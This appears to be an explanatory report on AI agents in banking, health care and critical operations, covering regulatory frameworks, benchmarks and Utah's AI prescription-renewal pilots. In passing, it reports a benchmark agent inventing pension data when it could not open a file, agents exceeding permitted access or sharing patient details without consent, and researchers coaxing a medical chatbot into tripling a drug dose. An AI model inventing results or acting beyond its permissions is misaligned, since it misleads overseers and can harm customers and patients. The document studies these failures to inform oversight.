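Banks already use AI in lending and fraud detection, but there is little public evidence of whether these systems include language models or what those models are allowed to do without an employee. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US supervisor of national banks, reported that banks of all sizes were exploring AI. According to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025), some had deployed sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting, detect fraud in real time and personalise customers' experience. Many of these models may be statistical scoring programs, which banks used long before language models.

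The evidence is weaker for disputes, customer identity checks, money-laundering alerts, investment advice and payments. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes moving money, making credit decisions and communicating with customers as common uses of AI at banks, but gives no figures. In the Cambridge survey, more than half of the firms that had adopted agents were still at the pilot stage. The survey doesn't show how many of the others let an agent complete a payment or close a money-laundering alert.

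### Two tests of financial work

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) tested an agent on the work of a wealth manager's assistant. The agent worked in a simulated office with a document store, a customer database, a chat service and a task tracker. Its 12 tasks included calculating capital gains, comparing a trust's beneficiaries with the trust deed, and arranging a meeting with a colleague. Code graded each task on several checkpoints, such as whether a file was in the right folder and its figures were correct. A task counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint.

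The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With brief instructions, it completed two of the 12 tasks and passed 49% of the checkpoints. It had the most trouble opening files and delivering results. It passed every checkpoint on a capital gains task, where it could open the data, but only one of five on a task to add up a client's assets, because it never opened the three source files. In other tasks, it calculated a result but failed to upload it, or wrote a chat message but never sent it. Calculation errors were less common, though the agent counted some income twice in a tax task.

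The agent sometimes invented data when it couldn't reach a file, as in a task on pension growth. For a bank, this is worse than an incomplete task, because a report with invented balances looks finished. The program that fetches the file should stop the task if the file doesn't arrive, rather than leave that decision to the model.

Milsom also ran the same tasks with detailed instructions that listed the steps, the required columns and where to save the result. The agent then completed four tasks and passed 69% of the checkpoints, at a slightly lower average cost. The detailed instructions also directed it to copies of the files already in its workspace, so some of the improvement may come from removing the file-access problem rather than from explaining the work better. The results show why a test of arithmetic alone would miss most of these failures, but twelve tasks with invented data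 and one old model are not enough to estimate how often a current agent would fail in a bank.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) tested newer models on five tasks using investment-banking documents: extracting the terms of a bond issue, extracting those of a share issue, finding earlier deals, profiling a company that issues securities, and comparing takeovers. Four judge models scored each draft from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including accuracy, links to evidence, consistent numbers and whether every required step was complete.

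| Model | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.15 |

On Ahuja's scale, a 4 means a draft needs minor edits or spot checks, and a 3 means a reviewer can use it after verifying specific claims. According to the main judge, Llama trailed by more than two points on finding earlier deals and on writing company profiles, but by only 0.84 on the simplest extraction task. It had more trouble finding and combining evidence than copying terms from a single document.

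These averages are a poor basis for approving a system. A draft with six perfect scores and a zero for inventing facts would average 4.29, about the same as the two Claude models, even though Ahuja's scale describes a zero as unusable. Two of the judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were also among the models they graded. The judges agreed only moderately. Their average correlation on whether a draft was useful for a decision was 0.52, which was close to the highest for any quality. Ahuja works in investment banking, but the published scores come from models rather than bankers who had to use the drafts.

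The benchmark also grades documents, so it can't show what happens when an agent acts on one. Neither Milsom nor Ahuja tested whether an agent gives customers the notices the law requires, so both could miss the kind of false pass that CXBench found in most of its banking runs.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its order-routing software. This is the best-documented failure of automation at a financial firm, though it involved no language model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

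When Knight installed new code on its eight servers, a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, and the missed server still contained that function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function once a customer's order was filled, and had not retested the function. So when customers' orders reached the missed server, it kept sending orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders to the market.

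Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew.

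The Knight failure shows that procedures and payments written in code still need limits, because the software followed its instructions exactly and each order it sent was individually valid. A check that compared orders sent with orders received could have stopped the router early. In the disputed-transfer system, a similar fault might post the same credit to thousands of accounts before anyone read a log. Capping the number and total value of credits per hour would limit the damage, whatever caused the fault.

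### Few public failures of language models

There are few detailed public accounts of language-model failures at named financial firms. This is weak evidence that the systems work, because banks have little reason to publish their mistakes, and some failures may never reach the people who handle incidents. The National Law Review notes that an agent could disclose a customer's information, change her records or make an unauthorised payment without any outage or break-in. Monitoring for intrusions might miss such failures.

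According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC warns that statements chatbots invent about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies could harm customers and create legal liability. A customer who is told the wrong fee may have no reason to question it, so complaints will reveal only some of these errors. Banks have to find the rest by comparing what the chatbot told customers with their own records.

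### The gap in the US guidance on models

US banks have had detailed guidance on managing the risks of their models since 2011. In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers how banks develop, test, validate, monitor and govern models. A bank might use it to check whether a credit score still predicts who will repay.

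The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude deterministic rule-based processes that use no such theory. They also exclude generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI because they consider both new and changing quickly.

Both main parts of the disputed-transfer system can therefore fall outside the guidance. The language model that reads the call is generative AI, and the rule engine that counts business days uses no statistical theory. If the bank also used a statistical score to estimate whether the transfer was fraudulent, the guidance could cover that score. The boundary is less clear for a rule such as "hold any first payment above $5,000 to a new recipient", which may count as part of a model if analysts set the $5,000 threshold using a statistical study of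 fraud losses.

The exclusion does not free the bank from any legal duty. Regulation E applies whether a person, a rule engine or a language model handles the dispute. The guidance was never binding, and the agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the exclusion means the bank loses a shared reference for how much testing and independent checking its examiners consider reasonable.

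In April, the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and they had not yet offered a replacement for the old guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the remaining work falls to every existing control function, from procurement to internal audit. It suggests testing whether the bank can immediately name a person, rather than a committee or department, who is accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

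### What OCC examiners may now consider

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, regardless of how capable the systems are. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. Crowell & Moring note that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had already released its own in September.

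In the attached document, the OCC (2026) groups 16 components under six "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them. The last column of the table below applies each pillar to the disputed-transfer system.

| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | Disputed-transfer example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may post provisional credits up to a set amount, but may not close an account |
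| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | The customer gets her money late |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A merchant's letter cannot trigger a payment |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives a daily list of late cases |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Employees take over disputes if the rule engine stops |
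| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | The bank repeats its tests when the supplier changes the model |

The OCC bases risk on what a system can do and how closely people supervise it, rather than how advanced its technology is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Knight's router fits the description of the rules-based agent. The example is also relevant to the gap in the April guidance, which doesn't count a deterministic program with no statistical theory as a model, however much money the program can move. But the OCC describes its framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, so it is unclear how closely examiners will apply it to a rule engine that only calculates dates.

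The framework also includes four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out as follows.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, while a person monitors it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
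| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data and reversible effects | Summaries for credit memos, research assistance |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data and stays under full human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

The same language model could fall into different tiers in the transfer case. If it only summarises the call for an employee who decides what to do, it resembles the Tier 3 examples, although it handles more sensitive data. If it writes to the customer itself, it resembles Tier 2, and if it can post credits without approval, it comes closer to Tier 1. A bank can therefore lower the risk by removing a permission, without changing the model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC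 does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

Engineering tools can also be riskier than they sound. General coding help is a Tier 4 example, but help with changes to internal code or data access belongs in Tier 2. If an assistant rewrites the rule that calculates Regulation E deadlines, a mistake could affect every later dispute, even though the assistant never deals with customers.

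A lower tier often depends on human review, which may be weak. According to Greenberg Traurig, reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action, and a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. If an employee approves 300 credits a day, averaging 20 seconds each, the bank's records would show human approval of every credit, but in practice the system would be making most of the decisions. An examiner could reasonably question whether the system belongs in Tier 3.

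The OCC is also concerned with how a system reaches a correct result. Crowell & Moring quote the framework as stating that activity outside an approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even if the result appears reasonable. If the transfer agent may read only the disputed account but opens the customer's mortgage file to confirm her address, the bank may have a control failure even if the address is right. To detect this, the bank needs a record of what the agent was allowed to open as well as what it opened.

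Suppliers make such records harder to get. Many software companies build their products on another company's model, so a bank may depend on a model provider it has no contract with. The bank remains accountable, and Greenberg Traurig recommend that it seek notice of model changes, access for audits and a way to end the contract. Simpson and colleagues' tests show why notice matters, since scores changed within a month even though the providers had announced no new versions. A contract might not have prevented these unannounced changes, because a promise to give notice of new versions may not cover small updates. Regular tests by the bank would be a useful second safeguard.

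Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the disputed transfer, a system could be 99% accurate on average and still get every case with a new account wrong, if such cases make up 1% of the total.

### What supervisors can enforce

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown note that it is largely written in terms of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The binding duties come from Regulation E, which sets the deadlines for the disputed transfer, and from other laws on fair lending, consumer protection and money laundering. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in an SEC case that also rested on a binding rule, which requires brokers with direct access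 to a market to have risk controls.

Recent changes have also narrowed what US examiners can formally criticise. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) when they want a bank to correct a deficiency. Crowell & Moring explain that, under OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, an MRA requires either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the AI framework is not enough alone. In describing the change, the OCC (2026) tells examiners and banks to prioritise material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

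This could produce odd results for AI systems. If the transfer agent fails to give a customer the legally required notice that she must confirm her report in writing, the bank has committed a violation that could support an MRA, even if the sum is small. If another bank's records are too poor to show whether its agent gave the notice, an examiner may find only a documentation problem, even though that bank could be committing the same violation hundreds of times. The OCC's priorities make sense if examiners previously spent too much time on paperwork, but for these systems the records are often the only way to find the violation.

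Regulation E also leaves open some questions about customers' own agents. Suppose the customer had given a shopping agent access to her account, and the agent made the $1,800 transfer. Crowell & Moring explain that giving the agent access does not by itself settle whether she authorised the payment or who must bear the loss. The answers also depend on her instructions, how the agent gained access and which company operates it. The bank's system would therefore need to check whether she uses such an agent, a step that a dispute process written a few years ago would not include. Some banks are restricting agents that log in with customers' credentials or rewriting their customer agreements, but the law still prevents banks from making consumers waive their rights.

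### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. They cover governance across the organisation (practices 1 to 4), managing risk from development to deployment (5 to 10), and risks from cyberattacks, technology and suppliers (11 and 12) (FSB, 2026). The FSB scheduled its final report for October. It presented the practices as a toolkit rather than an international standard, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. It also said it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from the most advanced models, although some would help. A bank that adopts all 12 may therefore still need further protection against an agent that attacks other systems or evades its limits.

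Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the group behind the practices. In November 2025, the Authority had proposed its own guidelines, which would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses, including agents, and assess how much each one matters. Breaching the Authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the Authority may consider a breach when it assesses an institution's overall risk. A breach can therefore matter more than a departure from the OCC's framework in the United States, which is not in itself a ground for formally criticising a bank.

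## What has happened in health care, and what do regulators ask for?

Hospitals and clinics use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, coding (translating diagnoses and treatments into standard codes, mostly for billing) and prior authorisation (getting an insurer's approval before a treatment). They also use it for clinical work such as triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), ordering tests and prescribing drugs. Clinical errors can harm patients directly. The first effect of an administrative error is usually lost time or money, but a wrongly refused authorisation can also delay treatment.

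The same task can belong to either group. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system from Expect Fitness that assigns diagnosis codes from a patient's questionnaire, then uses the codes to draft exercises for pelvic floor problems. A wrong code entered by a billing department may lead an insurer to reject a claim, whereas here it could give the patient the wrong exercises.

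A single wrong or missing fact can make a repeat prescription harmful. If software finds patients by name alone, it may open a father's record instead of his son's and renew the father's higher dose for the son. If a medication list still shows a drug that a hospital stopped last week, the patient may start taking it again. The system may also check the drug and dose correctly but not check whether a woman taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, is pregnant. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so its renewal should not be routine during pregnancy. In all three cases, the pharmacy receives a properly completed prescription and may have no reason to question it.

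### Hospital rules before language models

Hospitals used rule engines long before language models. Their decision-support systems compare a patient's record with written rules and alert the doctor to problems such as allergies. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of such systems, reports that research finds generally positive effects, including fewer medication errors and more timely diagnoses. But it also quotes a 2016 study by Adam Wright and others, which found signs that malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring were not good enough to catch them before they reached users.

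*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions at a range of health care organisations. A route is the way a drug enters the body, for example as a tablet or an eye drop. Some of the faulty rules produced unnecessary alerts, and others failed to produce alerts that were needed. A common cause was that a rule's list of routes included some that don't deliver the drug to the whole body.

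Suppose a rule reminds doctors to prescribe a beta blocker, a heart drug, after a heart attack unless the patient already takes one. Even if the rule's logic is correct, it will fail if its list of accepted ways to take the drug wrongly includes eye drops. A patient who uses beta-blocker drops for glaucoma would then count as treated, and the reminder would never appear.

Rules that once worked can also break. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and changes in clinical recommendations, workflows or hospital policy among the causes. Doctors may report an unnecessary alert because it annoys them, but an alert that fails to appear can go unnoticed for much longer. Hospitals can detect missing alerts by counting how often each alert appears and investigating any sudden drop. Similar malfunctions tend to occur at different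 organisations, so a fault found at one hospital is worth checking for at others.

A language model added to such a system can inherit these faults. If an agent treats the lack of an alert as permission to order a drug, a broken rule can lead to a harmful order. An agent should therefore call the rule and require an explicit result, as the bank's program does with its deadlines.

Rules also cover only the situations that someone has written down. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees into its record system to remind staff about some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that such systems struggled with the variety of cases Penda's clinicians saw each day. Penda then introduced an early assistant based on a language model and found some qualitative improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback.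 It still had to redesign the assistant to give advice at key decision points without overwhelming clinicians with alerts, which is also a problem with the older rules.

### Tests in simulated health records

Researchers now test whether agents can work in a patient's record as well as answer medical questions. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gives an agent access to the profiles of 100 patients, with more than 700,000 records, through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks. According to *Medmarks* (2026), some require the agent to interpret a laboratory threshold and titrate a dose of potassium, and the agent has at most eight rounds of requests to finish a task. The MedAgentBench researchers tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and concluded that the models were not yet ready to serve as highly reliable agents. Those models are now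 old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The second version of the benchmark added calculation tools and a memory that records new instructions after each failure. This probably helps, but it makes scores harder to interpret because the original 300 tasks come from only 10 templates. An instruction learned from one failure may help with many similar tasks but not with an unfamiliar request in a working hospital.

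Later benchmarks use more realistic records and tasks. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on clinical questions that can require searching thousands of records, putting events in order or recognising that the record contains no answer. The last of these matters because a missing allergy entry doesn't prove that the patient has no allergies. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses longer tasks, based on real consultations, in which an agent must find the evidence, reason about it, place orders or referrals and document the result. Code then checks the agent's actions against the final state of the record. A separate panel of physicians validated the tasks.

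None of these benchmarks can measure whether a patient got better. A final record can also look right even when the agent broke procedure, as in the wheelchair case in BABA-Bench, where the agent shared a patient's details without asking him. A hospital would need to add checks for consent and identity before using such scores to approve an agent.

### What Utah lets an AI renew

Utah has gone further than these tests by giving an AI system a role in real prescriptions. In January 2026, it launched a pilot with Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

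A patient proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, compares the name on the label with her verified identity and queries Surescripts, which holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise, it asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the treatment is working. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor.

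The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. It may renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injections. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor if they have concerns.

Ordinary code can do much of this, including checking the drug list, the length of the renewal and whether two doses match. The medical assessment is less suited to code because it depends on what the patient says and how the model interprets it.

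The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. In October 2026, Utah added a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app can write new prescriptions for acne treatments as well as renew existing ones. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of the pilot's phases, and Holland & Knight give the conditions for moving between them.

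| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: eight acne creams and gels |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% each month |
| Result needed to reduce review | Agreement rate measured, but no minimum stated | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed case that required a stop or immediate referral |

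Nolla's conditions are clearer because anyone can check whether it has met them. Its second condition also prevents a high average from hiding a dangerous miss. The Doctronic agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't state what result would be good enough. The state has to approve any move to the next phase, and it bases that decision on more general evidence of safety.

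Published accounts also disagree about Doctronic's second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will then check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision. The difference matters because in the second phase, unlike the first, patients can receive a drug before any doctor has reviewed the renewal.

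After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

### What the first results measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

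When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. This count is generous because the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would pass with the 97% figure but fail with the earlier one, so anyone who sets a threshold must also specify how to count disagreements.

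For every 1,000 requests, these rates give 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the first doctor questioned and 22 that neither doctor supported. In the first phase, a doctor can stop those 22 before they reach a pharmacy. If the rates stayed the same in the third phase, a 5–10% sample would include only one or two of them. Some of the 22 might be harmless, since the doctors asked for more information and didn't necessarily conclude that the drug was unsafe.

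The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement can't show that the system asked every necessary question or that the patient answered correctly. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a similar warning from the board's chair, Alan Smith, that patients may leave out parts of their medical history, intentionally or not. Reading the AI's recommendation first may also make doctors more likely to agree with it. A better test would give some of the reviewing doctors the full medical record, or have them interview the patient without seeing the recommendation.

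Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has begun an independent review. The sample was small, and the published accounts don't give the number of cases. The company's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

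There is even less evidence about patients' health. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and the doctors disagreed. But the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were not due until later phases. Patients who stop taking a drug or develop a side effect slowly may never report it to the company.

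### What a pharmacy record leaves out

The system's main outside source is a record of which drugs pharmacies dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares this with a full health record, which may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, allergies and notes from recent hospital stays. A hospital may have stopped a drug that the dispensing record still shows as an active prescription, and the system's search for a newer prescription would not detect this.

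Critics wanted the state to require access to a patient's full record. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask why if they refuse. One argument for this approach is that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Another is that other services already renew drugs with limited information. For example, a Utah pharmacist can use the pharmacy's own records to provide an emergency refill, which may be a 30-day supply.

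The comparison is only partly convincing, as the Office acknowledges. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The pilot also covers long-term treatment, where changes in kidney function or blood pressure matter most.

The Office nevertheless thinks a full record would add only modest protection, because the drug list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Its own memorandum weakens this argument. It says kidney tests are relevant for the diabetes drug metformin and proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, and both drugs are on the list.

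Its other proposals for riskier drugs are more useful, because many are explicit rules that a rule engine could enforce. The Office wants flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the system should ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send the case to a doctor if any answer is "yes". The first refill should last 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor at about day 90.

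The rules still rely on the patient's answers. If she doesn't recognise black stools as a sign of bleeding and answers "no", the engine will apply the rule correctly and let the renewal proceed. Laboratory results on file are a better safeguard because they don't depend on her recognising symptoms. The Office proposes to require current results before the system releases these drugs. By November 2026, the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay.

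### Why doctors objected

On its status page, the Office calls routine renewals administrative work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed in a letter of 20 April. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it immediately.

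The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's main objection applies most strongly to the third, when doctors will review only a sample of renewals. The board unanimously ratified its letter in May.

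Public Citizen, a consumer group, also supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a patient's dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They did not test the pilot itself, which has some separate safeguards. For example, the comparison with the dispensing record should catch a renewal at triple the dose.

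Doctronic argues that delay is dangerous too. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. The state's memorandum cites a similar estimate of deaths. Quicker renewals could therefore help, but these figures don't measure how many people this system helps. To find out, the state could compare how consistently similar patients take their medication with and without the service, and how often each group needs urgent care.

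The state also found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, which the company's terms would have undermined.

Utah has handled the newer pilots differently. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. The state has also signed agreements with two large health systems, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part.

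### When the system changes

In commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may significantly change a system after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received. For example, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some of its referrals too cautious.

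Adjusting the system to make fewer unnecessary referrals would help patients, but it could also cause the system to approve cases that need a doctor. The company should therefore rerun the earlier cases and report unnecessary referrals and wrongful approvals separately. The agreement requires written approval to amend the proposal, but the proposal already allows regular updates to guidelines and safety settings. Its phases are based on patient numbers rather than system versions, so a model could change substantially after the first 250 patients without automatically returning to full review.

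Since a 2022 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. Changes that stay within the approved plan don't need a new submission. For a renewal system, a plan might let the manufacturer clarify questions about side effects after a fixed set of tests, but adding a new class of drugs would require a new review.

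### Where advice becomes a medical device

Such a plan is relevant only if the software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can fall outside that definition. To be excluded, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying primarily on the software.

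A tool that shows a doctor a patient's latest kidney test and the relevant guideline could meet these conditions. A system that approves a renewal without a doctor does not meet them, because no professional reviews its advice before it takes effect. Nolla's app probably falls outside the exclusion even when doctors review every prescription, because it analyses photographs of the patient's face to assess a medical condition.

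Utah can't change this federal line. According to Holland & Knight, the state's agreements only stop it from enforcing some of its own rules, within the limits of each pilot, and don't lower the professional standard of care. Federal law on devices, prescriptions and controlled substances still applies. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, so for now the practical limits come mostly from the state agreement and the courts.

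In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. By law, only authorised professionals can prescribe prescription-only medicines, so a British clinic could have a model gather the facts and draft a prescription renewal, but a prescriber would have to authorise it. Suppliers to the National Health Service also prepare clinical safety cases, which link a system's known hazards to the evidence that they are under control.

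## What has happened in critical operations, and what do authorities ask for?

Safety cases like those that NHS suppliers prepare are also standard in nuclear power, where the evidence has to support far lower failure rates. Nuclear power is one of the critical operations, which keep essential services running safely. Others include industrial control, where computers measure and adjust physical equipment such as waterworks valves or power station turbines, and transport control, where they set railway signals or regulate road traffic. IT operations are also critical when essential services depend on them. For example, a hospital can lose access to its records if a cloud provider's staff delete the wrong server.

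Operational technology (OT) refers to computers that monitor or move physical equipment. An OT failure can cause an explosion, which can't be undone the way the bank in the transfer case can reverse a duplicate credit the next day.

### Advice and action

A model that can open a valve, or change software that customers are using, can cause harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a person decides whether to act on the output of a model that only answers questions from manuals or drafts a maintenance plan.

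*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It gives examples of AI uses at each level of the Purdue model, a common way of describing how a plant's computer systems fit together.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
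| 0 | Sensors and devices that move equipment | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

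The examples mix established and potential uses, so they don't show how common each use is. According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, which learn patterns from data such as sensor readings. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

In IT operations, agents now work more directly on the equipment. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) lists products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the deployed systems, along with general coding agents that engineers use on clusters, the groups of computers that run an online service.

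### Keeping protection separate from control

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems. An overview by its publisher (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel. When the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds to stop the vessel from bursting.

Opening this valve is a protective function. A separate control system keeps the pressure in its normal range. If the control system fails, whether through a software bug, an operator's typing error or a bad setting from a language model, the valve should still open. It can do so only if it doesn't depend on whatever failed. If the valve and the control system rely on the same pressure sensor, for example, one stuck reading disables both.

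HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, expects protective systems to be sufficiently independent of control systems. Engineers can physically separate the two systems' sensors, wiring and logic, and build the systems with different technology. HSE also describes interlocks, which block commands that could create a hazard. An interlock might prevent a heater from starting while its tank is empty. Interlocks work the same way whether the command comes from an operator, ordinary code or an AI agent.

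The standard sets targets for protective functions at four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the probabilities, which are converted here to odds and hours, and IEC gives the matching risk reductions.

| Level | If needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | If needed more often or continuously: one dangerous failure per | Factor by which it reduces risk |
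|---|---|---|---|
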